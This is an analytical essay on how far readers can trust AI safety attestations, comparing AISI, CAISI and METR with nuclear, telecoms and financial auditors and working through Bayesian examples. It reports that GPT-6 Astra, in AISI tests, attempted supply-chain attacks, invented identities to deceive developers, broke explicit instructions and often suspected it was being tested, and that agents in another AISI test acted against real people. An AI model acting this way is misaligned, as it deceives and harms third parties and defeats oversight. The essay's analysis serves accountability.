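AISI is fairly open about the limits of such results. In a post on how fast AI is improving at cyber tasks, it calls evaluations "an imperfect measure of AI's real-world impact". When Anthropic suggested that its Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for public release, AISI's findings supported part of that case but left the most alarming part open. Its researchers found the model a "step up" from earlier ones but, according to Quinn in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, could not determine whether it could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

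AISI has also published its own failures. According to its *Incident Report*, AI agents in a routine cyber test took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off. A private evaluator that depends on developers for access might have been tempted not to disclose such an accident.

CAISI has published less about American models, and its best-known reports concern Chinese ones. In 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. MeriTalk quotes CAISI's disclaimer that including a model "does not imply recommendation or endorsement". But in NIST's announcement of the same report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees CAISI, used the results to promote the American industry, saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying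 on foreign AI is dangerous.

### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In the safety overview of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the model "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor, and stronger at respecting security boundaries. The overview does not mention AISI's alignment tests, whose much less favourable results appear in a later section of the card.

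AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In some runs, Astra tried a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people depend on. It wrote malicious code for an outside open-source project, invented identities to deceive the developers, and first made useful contributions to win their trust. Other AI models simulated the network, so nobody was harmed.

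Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clearer instructions prevented most of the attacks, but Astra still made some that its instructions forbade.

AISI published its own post on 28 September, 25 days after the system card. In the summary, AISI states that Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI's section on the AISI tests gives the counts for Astra but no figures for earlier models, so readers of the card could not see that these results ran counter to the company's headline claim.

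Both claims may be true, because a model can behave better than its predecessor in ordinary work and worse in a situation designed to elicit misbehaviour. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers need both results, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing AISI's.

The card also includes AISI's caveats. AISI tested only "a small band of undesired behaviors" and could have missed others. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the exercise is simulated, the 12% is much weaker evidence of what it would do outside a test. AISI was running further experiments on this. In a separate set of tests, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted, a result that the title of its September post does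 not convey.

### More than 40 evaluations without results

CAISI's main public statement of 2026 about unreleased models is much less detailed. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments. NIST didn't name the models or give any results.

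A reader therefore can't match any of these evaluations with a developer's account of the same work. The closest earlier case is from September 2025, when NIST (2025) announced that CAISI had helped OpenAI and Anthropic find security problems, and directed readers to the companies' blog posts for the improvements they had made. OpenAI's post said that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that an attack using them worked about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day.

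CAISI vouched that the work had taken place, and OpenAI, the company it had tested, told the public what CAISI had found. This reverses the usual arrangement for an attestation. OpenAI's account may well be complete, but a company can choose to describe only the flaws it has fixed.

Since then CAISI has published even less. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. His *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) also describes an executive order of 2 June that calls for a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and lets the National Security Agency's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White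 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The centre had stopped publishing its research by November, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That is slightly too broad, because AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July, and on 24 November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) But guidance on how to test models doesn't show how a particular model performed.

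### Mythos 5.1 and voluntary access

AISI has told the public more than CAISI, but it can only report on models it is able to test. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first submitting it to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. Citing the *Financial Times*, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had given similar American organizations access.

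*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern in the British government and inside AISI. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that only the US government would review the most advanced models.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official who gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have shared Mythos 5.1 with AISI if the White House hadn't made the request.

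On 12 October the British government announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was "very confident" of this but warned that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In a written answer of 3 December, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister said that AISI was still testing the most capable models before release and had strong relations with Anthropic.

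Britain regained its access by lobbying, but could lose it again. AISI had no legal right to the model and needed the cooperation of both a company and a foreign government. Meanwhile, METR, a nonprofit with no public authority, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days.

When AISI publishes nothing about a model, the public usually can't tell whether it found nothing worth reporting, kept the results secret or never received the model. AISI could remove some of this doubt by publishing a quarterly list of the models it asked to test before release and those it received. The list would make it harder for developers to leave AISI out unnoticed, without revealing any test results.

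### The Huawei board's "limited assurance"

Britain has published a graded conclusion about secret evidence controlled by a foreign company. In 2010 Huawei, a Chinese supplier of telephone network equipment, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and searched the company's products and source code for weaknesses.

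In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government set up an oversight board in response, which first met in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, later chaired the board. Its other members came from government, the telephone companies and Huawei.

The board published a report every year. In its early reports, it concluded that the centre's work gave assurance that the risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated. In July 2018 it said it could give "only limited assurance" of this, and it repeated the phrase in later years.

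One reason for the change was that the centre couldn't confirm that the source code it inspected was the code running in British networks. Huawei's process for turning source code into a working program did not reliably produce the same program twice. AI evaluators have a similar problem when they can't tell whether the model they tested is the one customers use. The board was also worried about ageing software from other suppliers that would soon stop receiving security updates.

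In 2019 the board reported no material progress on these problems. As an example of poor engineering, it said the software for one type of mobile base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. The board also reported that the National Cyber Security Centre did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects. Without that statement, many readers would have taken "limited assurance" as an indirect accusation of spying.

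The board relied on a yearly audit by the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check the evaluation centre's independence. The auditors examined whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre through its budget, recruitment, choice of products to test or reports. In 2018 they had no major concerns. The audit could show that Huawei was not interfering with the centre's engineers, but not that they had found every serious flaw.

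"Limited assurance" is also an accounting term, but the board used it differently. Accountants give limited assurance when they have agreed in advance to do less work than an audit requires. The board lowered its assurance because the centre had done its work and found problems, which is closer to a qualified opinion. An attester that uses the term should therefore explain whether it did less work or found problems.

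The public could learn something from the change between 2017 and 2018 without seeing the code, because the board answered much the same question each year. AISI has no equivalent sentence that it repeats for every model. Its reports contain more information about individual tests, but a reader can't easily tell whether AISI has become more or less confident in a developer.

In 2020 the British government ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It did so mainly because new American sanctions had disrupted Huawei's supply of chips, and the downgrade was not the deciding factor.

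### The IAEA's conclusions depend on access

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Much of its evidence is confidential, but each year it publishes conclusions whose wording depends on each country's agreement with the agency and on what inspectors could establish. The table leaves out the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, which choose the facilities they offer for inspection.

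| Access the country has granted | What the IAEA can conclude if it finds no sign of diversion |
|---|---|
| A comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, and the IAEA has finished its wider evaluation | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| The same agreements, but the IAEA has not finished that evaluation | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| A comprehensive agreement only | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
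| An agreement that covers only specified material and facilities (India, Israel and Pakistan) | The material and facilities covered remained in peaceful activities |
| No agreement in force | No conclusion |

A conclusion about a state's "declared" nuclear material is much weaker than one about "all" of its nuclear material. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's declared material was where it should be, while Iraq was running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they regularly visited. The IAEA's conclusion was accurate about the declared material but useless for judging whether Iraq was trying to build a bomb.

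The IAEA's members responded with the additional protocol, which they approved in 1997. It gives inspectors more information, lets them visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and lets them collect dust and other samples that can reveal undeclared work. A country has to accept this scrutiny to get the stronger conclusion, but accepting it doesn't guarantee that conclusion. For 2023 the IAEA gave the stronger conclusion to 74 countries and the weaker one to 62 others that had both agreements in force.

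AISI or CAISI could standardise its wording in the same way. After ten days with a model, it might conclude only that "the version we received" showed no sign of a dangerous behaviour. If it could search training records, it might extend the conclusion to every training run the developer had declared. It would need to account for all of the company's computing power before writing "all training runs". A developer that wanted a stronger statement would have to grant more access, and readers could tell from the wording what the institute had been unable to check.

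Nuclear inspectors have two advantages that AI testers lack. Countries grant them access under binding agreements, and they can weigh what they are looking for. The IAEA plans its inspections around the amount of material that might be enough for a bomb, which for plutonium is eight kilograms. Nobody has a comparable unit for dangerous abilities or hidden goals in an AI model.

### Public and private attesters compared

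In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied nine auditing systems in industries such as aviation, finance and nuclear power to work out who should audit advanced AI. They compared auditors on independence, resources, competence and access. Public scrutiny can keep public bodies independent, and legal mandates and security clearances can give them access. Auditors that companies choose for themselves can adapt more quickly but are less independent.

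Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that require access to a model's internals. They would leave much of the rest, including tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs, to private auditors under public oversight. In the industries they studied, governments were more involved where the risks were severe, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. But they did not measure how well the audits worked, so their study supports its description of government practice better than it supports its recommendations.

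In 2026 neither AISI nor CAISI had all the advantages that Stein and colleagues attribute to public bodies. They had security clearances, which let them compare a model's advice on weapons with classified knowledge, but they lacked legal power over developers, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1. A British law could require companies to submit models to AISI before selling them in Britain, but an American developer might delay its British release, or its own government might forbid it to comply.

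Money is a more basic problem in the United States. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this work. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. At $250,000 a year per specialist, including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Anthropic plans to invest about 20 times CAISI's budget each year in its evaluation work with Accenture.

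Government attesters also have their own interests. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American business, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. AISI is more distant from the companies, but British ministers must weigh any criticism of an American developer against their need for its next model.

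Elected politicians can question a public body. Budd could demand an explanation from the White House, and a British MP who asked about Anthropic on 30 November received a minister's answer three days later. METR has no comparable duty to reply. But these questions have produced few findings. More than four months after Budd's letter, the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and the British answer contained one general sentence about AISI's tests. METR told the public more about Anthropic in its heavily redacted November assessment than CAISI did about more than 40 evaluations in its May announcement.

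## How much a reader should believe an attestation

A clean statement from an attester is good evidence only if the attester would probably have said something else if the claim were false. Readers who can't see the evidence can still roughly estimate how likely that is from what they know about the attester, its access and its agreement with the developer. The next few paragraphs use illustrative numbers to show which of these facts matter most.

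### What a clean statement is worth

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't reliably evade its monitoring system, and a well-informed reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the claim is false. An attester examines the evidence. If the claim is true, the attester gives a clean statement 95% of the time, and the other 5% of the time raises a false alarm or can't decide. If the claim is false, the attester still gives a clean statement 30% of the time.

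Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 800 would be true, and the attester would clear 760 of them. It would also clear 60 of the 200 false ones. Of the 820 cleared claims, 60 would be false, so a reader who sees that a claim was cleared can lower their estimate of the chance that it is false from 20% to about 7%.

The size of the drop depends on the ratio between 95% and 30%, called the likelihood ratio. If the attester also cleared 95% of false claims, readers would learn nothing from its statement, however careful it sounded. Readers who start with different estimates can also reasonably draw different conclusions from the same attestation. A reader who began with a 50% chance that the claim was false would end at 24%.

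An attester clears a false claim either because it misses the problem or because it notices the problem and plays it down. Suppose one attester misses the problem in 20% of false claims and plays it down in another 10%. An equally skilled attester that depends on the developer for most of its income also misses 20%, but plays the problem down in another 60%, so it clears 80% of false claims. If a claim has a 20% chance of being false beforehand, a clean statement from the second attester lowers that chance only to about 17%. The pollution auditors in Gujarat whom factories chose and paid were probably closer to the second attester.

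Nobody has published data on how often an AI attester catches errors. Researchers could estimate this by giving attesters risk reports with planted errors and counting how many they catch. Until then, an attester's past disagreements are a useful clue to its reliability. METR found Anthropic's February 2026 case on automated research inadequate, which makes METR's agreement on other occasions more informative. If an attester has issued 30 favourable statements and no unfavourable ones, readers can't tell whether all 30 clients deserved them or the attester approves everyone.

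### Trying several attesters

A developer with a false claim can improve its chances of getting it cleared by asking more than one attester. If it asks three independent attesters, each as good as the first one above, there is a 66% chance that at least one clears the claim. If the developer publishes only that clearance, the reader's estimate of the chance that the claim is false should drop to about 14%, rather than 7%.

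If the developer had to publish all three results, three clean statements would lower the chance that the claim is false to less than 1%, while one clean statement and two refusals would raise it to about 94%. A reader who sees a single clean statement therefore needs to know whether the developer asked anyone else about the same claim. The attester can ask the developer for a written answer and include it in its statement.

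Several clean statements are weaker evidence if the attesters could all make the same mistake, such as relying on the same false answer from the company. Suppose that 20% of false claims would fool every attester, and that the attesters' other errors are independent. Three clean statements would then leave a 6% chance that the claim is false, hardly less than one statement would leave. A second attester is most useful if it checks different records or uses different methods.

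| What the reader sees | Chance of seeing this if the claim is true | Chance of seeing this if it is false | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean statement from one independent attester | 95% | 30% | 7% |
| A clean statement from one dependent attester | 95% | 80% | 17% |
| One clean statement, when the developer could try three attesters | Almost 100% | 66% | 14% |
| Clean statements from all three attesters, with independent errors | 86% | 3% | Under 1% |
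| Clean statements from all three attesters, with a shared blind spot | 86% | 20% | 6% |

### What silence tells a reader

Now suppose there is only one attester, and the developer publishes the attester's statement only if it is clean. Of the original 1,000 claims, 140 false ones and 40 true ones would then have no published statement. Readers who know that the review took place but see no statement should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that this claim is false from 20% to about 78%.

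Readers often don't know whether anyone carried out a review. If they think there was a 50% chance of one, silence raises the chance that the developer's claim is false only to about 29%, because most silent developers never asked for a review. A bad result therefore hurts a developer much less if it can hide that the review took place. Terms such as METR's "silent exit" keep readers from finding out whether there was a review.

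With a single attester, a published clean statement has the same 7% chance of being false with or without a veto over publication. The veto keeps unfavorable statements from readers.

Silence can also have an innocent cause, such as a late review or the departure of staff who should have published it to other work. If a fifth of clean statements never appeared for such reasons, the chance that the claim was false, given silence after a known review, would be 44% instead of 78%. If attesters announced each review at the start, with an expected publication date, readers could more easily tell a slow review from one the developer has suppressed.

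Economists have a more general argument about silence, called unravelling. Asseyer and Weksler trace it to work by Viscusi, Grossman, Hart and Milgrom around 1980. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best ones do so. Buyers then assume that the remaining sellers are below average, so the best of those have a reason to prove their quality too. This continues until only the worst sellers stay silent.

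In practice the process often stops early. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026) reviews evidence that sellers disclose selectively, delay bad news or hide it in complex disclosures. The paper suggests that AI suppliers can do the same by advertising favourable benchmarks and saying little about safety risks.

Dutch company accounts show that missing documents can be informative. In *Accountability under pressure*, Bosman examined 572 organizations that were subject to compulsory audits and went bankrupt between 2012 and 2020. In the year before bankruptcy, only 12% filed their audited accounts, or a valid exemption, on time. Bosman regards late and missing accounts as an important early warning. Creditors can use this warning because a legal deadline tells them when a document is missing, but few AI attestations have a deadline.

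### Why a certifier may prefer to reveal little

An attester can be honest and still tell readers very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier without competitors that decides what to reveal and what to charge, in a market where sellers know the quality of their products but buyers don't. Under certain conditions, the certifier makes the most profit by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

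A simplified example shows why. Suppose the values of sellers' products are evenly spread between $0 and $100. If the certifier publishes each product's exact value, its most profitable fee is $25. Only sellers of the better half of the products will pay that, so the certifier earns an average of $12.50 across all sellers.

Suppose the certifier instead passes all products that are worth anything and publishes only the fact that they passed. Buyers will pay $50, the average value, for a certified product, and they assume that a product without a certificate is worthless. Every seller will therefore pay almost $50 for a certificate. Buyers learn almost nothing, and the certifier earns about four times as much as before.

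This result depends on the certifier having no rivals and on sellers being unable to change the quality of what they sell. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes that when producers choose their quality, a certifier has to reveal some information to give them a reason to invest in it. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) found that a certifier raises quality in that case, but by less than full information would. Lizzeri's original paper also showed that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

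Some product labels also show little more than a pass. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, which give products a pass or a fail, typically keep exact test results confidential. The voluntary American Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives the expected energy cost.

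Lizzeri's model fits METR poorly because METR takes no fees from developers for its evaluations. The model also assumes that quality is fixed, but developers can make their AI systems safer. It would fit better if insurers or large customers began to insist on a certificate from a single approved firm. Every developer would then have to buy one, and the firm would have little reason to publish anything that might embarrass a client. More competition might help, but only if readers could see which attesters a developer had tried. Otherwise developers could choose the most lenient one.

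### The expectation gap

Readers of financial audits have long believed more than the auditor meant. *Changes in auditing/accounting standards and auditor's going concern reporting* (Ryu and Clifton) defines the expectation gap as the difference between what users of accounts believe auditors are responsible for and what auditors believe they are responsible for.

In a 1993 study, the accounting researcher Brenda Porter divided the audit expectation gap by cause. Some of it comes from people expecting things that no auditor could reasonably do. Some comes from weak standards, which don't require work that auditors could reasonably do, and the rest comes from auditors who fail to do what the standards already require. This distinction is useful for AI because each cause needs a different remedy. Readers who expect an attester to guarantee that a model will never cause a catastrophe need a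 better explanation of what attestation can do, but if they expect the attester to have searched the training logs, its agreement may need to require that search.

Much of the argument about the gap concerns bankruptcy. American auditors must add a "going-concern" warning to their report if they have substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for about another year. Many investors and lenders treat the absence of a warning as a forecast that the company will survive, but auditors don't. American standard-setters strengthened the rule in 1988, partly to narrow the gap.

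Share prices suggest that investors read meaning into the lack of a warning. *Information Transfer of Bankruptcy Announcements* cites earlier research in which bankrupt companies' shares fell further if the auditor had given no warning, and it found that rivals' shares also fell further in those cases. Some of the difference for the bankrupt companies must be timing, since a warning lets the price fall earlier. The effect on rivals is better evidence, because it suggests that investors began to doubt companies whose own auditors had said nothing new.

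### How often auditors miss a bankruptcy

Ryu and Clifton looked up the last audit reports of 462 American companies that later went bankrupt. In 235 cases (51%), the auditor had given a clean opinion without a going-concern warning. The Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) had issued warnings for 43% of their bankrupt clients, and smaller firms for 62%. From 2017 to 2019, the Big Four issued warnings for only nine of 34 bankrupt clients. Big Four clients are usually healthier, which may make warnings harder to justify, and 34 is a small sample.

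Large companies have also failed without warning. The American Bankruptcy Institute notes that 12 of the 20 largest American bankruptcies up to that time took place in 2001 and 2002, and that all 12 companies had received unqualified audit opinions.

The 51% figure is probably auditing's closest equivalent to the 30% in the example above, since it measures how often the auditor gave no warning before things went wrong. But it isn't the share of those audits that were bad, because a company can publish accurate accounts and then lose its main customer, or an auditor can judge the risk sensibly and be unlucky.

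In the Netherlands, by contrast, Bosman found only 39 cases among about 184,000 audits in which an auditor gave no warning and the organization went bankrupt within 12 months of the date of its accounts. But audited Dutch organizations rarely go bankrupt, so an auditor who never warned anyone would also have been right nearly every time. Bosman also estimates that more than 99% of the warnings were not followed by bankruptcy within 12 months, and about 92% were not within 36 months. Some of the organizations that received warnings may have survived because they restructured or refinanced.

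An AI attester that has cleared 50 models without a catastrophe has the same kind of record as these Dutch auditors.

### What inspectors mean by a deficient audit

American inspectors also publish the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection: Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) counts an audit as seriously deficient if the firm had not obtained enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion when it signed. Inspectors found this in three of the 64 Deloitte audits they reviewed.

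A company's accounts can be correct even if the audit of them was deficient. In one of the three cases, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the prices that a consumer-goods company used to record revenue in certain business units, and one of its samples was too small. The prices may well have been correct, but Deloitte had not done enough to know. The inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts are correct either, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but not its books. None of the three cases led to a finding that Deloitte's opinion was incorrect.

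The rates vary widely between firms, as Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report:

| Firm or group | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gives a rate of 39% for 2024, down from 46% in 2023, across all inspected firms, including many smaller ones.

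These figures probably overstate how common bad audits are, because inspectors mostly choose audits they consider risky. At Deloitte they chose only 12 of the 64 at random, and all three deficient audits were among those chosen for risk. But inspectors examine only parts of each audit, so they could miss problems elsewhere.

Very few deficient audits lead to corrected accounts. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) states that only one of the 312 audits reviewed at the six largest firms in 2025 resulted in a restatement. By the firms' individual figures, about 39 of those audits were deficient. The point is fair, although the centre represents the audit industry and has an interest in making it.

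The sharp improvement in 2025 may not mean that audits got better. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the inspectors may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been between 14% and 17%. The article estimates the odds that chance explains EY's improvement at one in 6,000. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private, so outsiders can't see whether the board removed any.

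The article presents this as speculation. Still, inspection reports need the same scrutiny as attestations, since a low deficiency rate could result from good auditors or weak inspectors. Elsewhere, though, the share of inspected listed-company audits with at least one finding rose again in 2025, according to an international group of audit regulators cited in Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

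### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably didn't exist. EY had given it clean audit opinions for years. According to the *Financial Times*, for at least three years EY didn't ask a Singapore bank directly about money that Wirecard claimed to hold there, and relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself.

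The failure concerned whether the money was in the bank, one of the easiest things in the accounts to check. AI attesters should take this seriously when they accept a developer's answer about something they could look up in the original records.

Wirecard also shows how a company can use careful wording to make an investigation's findings sound much more reassuring than they are. Its supervisory board had hired KPMG to investigate allegations of fraud. In April 2020 Wirecard told investors that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence. KPMG's report, published days later, said it could not confirm whether a large part of the company's revenue was genuine, because it lacked the necessary records.

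### What labels do to people's trust

Most people will see an attestation as a short label or a line in an advertisement. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much AI certification labels affect trust.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 people, in which labels certifying AI systems as trustworthy had large effects on trust. Participants imagined using fictional systems, such as one that screened job applications, and some saw the label. In the largest experiment, most of whose participants lived in Britain, the label raised trust in a system's competence by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale and a measure of emotional trust by about a point. The emotional trust measure included whether the system "cares about my well-being", which no panel of experts could have established about a program for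 screening job applicants.

In the second experiment, a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one. Listing principles made the label look more informative, though it contained no test results. In the third, people trusted an unlabelled system less after seeing a labelled one. The researchers had told them that the system had no label, but not whether it had failed an assessment or never applied for one. The researchers also found no sign that the label's effect differed between job applications and music recommendations, although a reader ought to demand better evidence when more is at stake.

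Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust*, found that trust seals generally made no difference to how much people trusted an AI system, except that people trusted the system more if they trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals that verified the system, but understood those seals least. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, conducted 12 interviews and surveyed 302 people, and concluded that labels could communicate trustworthiness and were especially good at easing worries about privacy and data.

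The studies may disagree partly because they used different labels and gave people different amounts of information about the issuers. They measured whether people trusted a system, not whether it deserved their trust. An interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) drew a similar distinction between trusting AI in general and trusting a label as a guide to a model's performance.

Erlei and colleagues came closer to measuring good judgment. Over ten rounds, participants could choose an AI system to help with each task from a pool of ten, some of them poor. With no information about quality, people used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped people avoid the poor ones. The benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. But even with full information,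 people delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Partial disclosure can be useful, but readers may still draw the wrong conclusion from accurate information.

Caveats may not help much either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people who used an AI system that tended to flatter them. Explicit warnings about the flattery slightly lowered their opinion of the system but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced them. An attester shouldn't assume that listing limitations will correct the impression left by a confident headline.

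### Four misreadings to check for

Companies and journalists often quote attestations in a shortened form, and readers should look for four mistakes in particular.

An attestation may cover much less than the claim it appears to support. Suppose that calling a model "safe" means it avoids four separate dangers, and that the claim about each danger has a 20% chance of being false. The chance that at least one claim is false is 59%. A good attestation about one danger lowers the chance for that claim to 7%, but lowers the overall chance only to about 53%.

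The attester may also have examined an older model. If there is a one in four chance that later training has made the attestation irrelevant, the chance that the claim is false rises from 7% back to about 10%. Each update raises it further, so readers should compare the model version and date in the statement with the product they are using. A recent publication date doesn't guarantee that the attester examined the current model, as METR's November summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 showed.

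A government institute can test a model without approving it, so the developer can truthfully say that it worked with the institute whether the results were good or bad. If the developer would say so equally often in both cases, the reader's estimate should stay at 20%. CAISI's announcement of more than 40 evaluations has this weakness.

The last mistake is to treat an attester's agreement as proof. Suppose a developer claims that its model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and suppose the chance is one in 20 if that claim is false. After a clean statement from the independent attester in the first example, there is still a 7% chance that the claim is false. Taking both possibilities into account, the reader should put the risk at about one in 220, more than four times what the developer claims. About four-fifths of that risk comes from the possibility that the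 attester is wrong, so the reader will usually learn more by asking how the attester could have missed a problem than by studying the wording of its conclusion.
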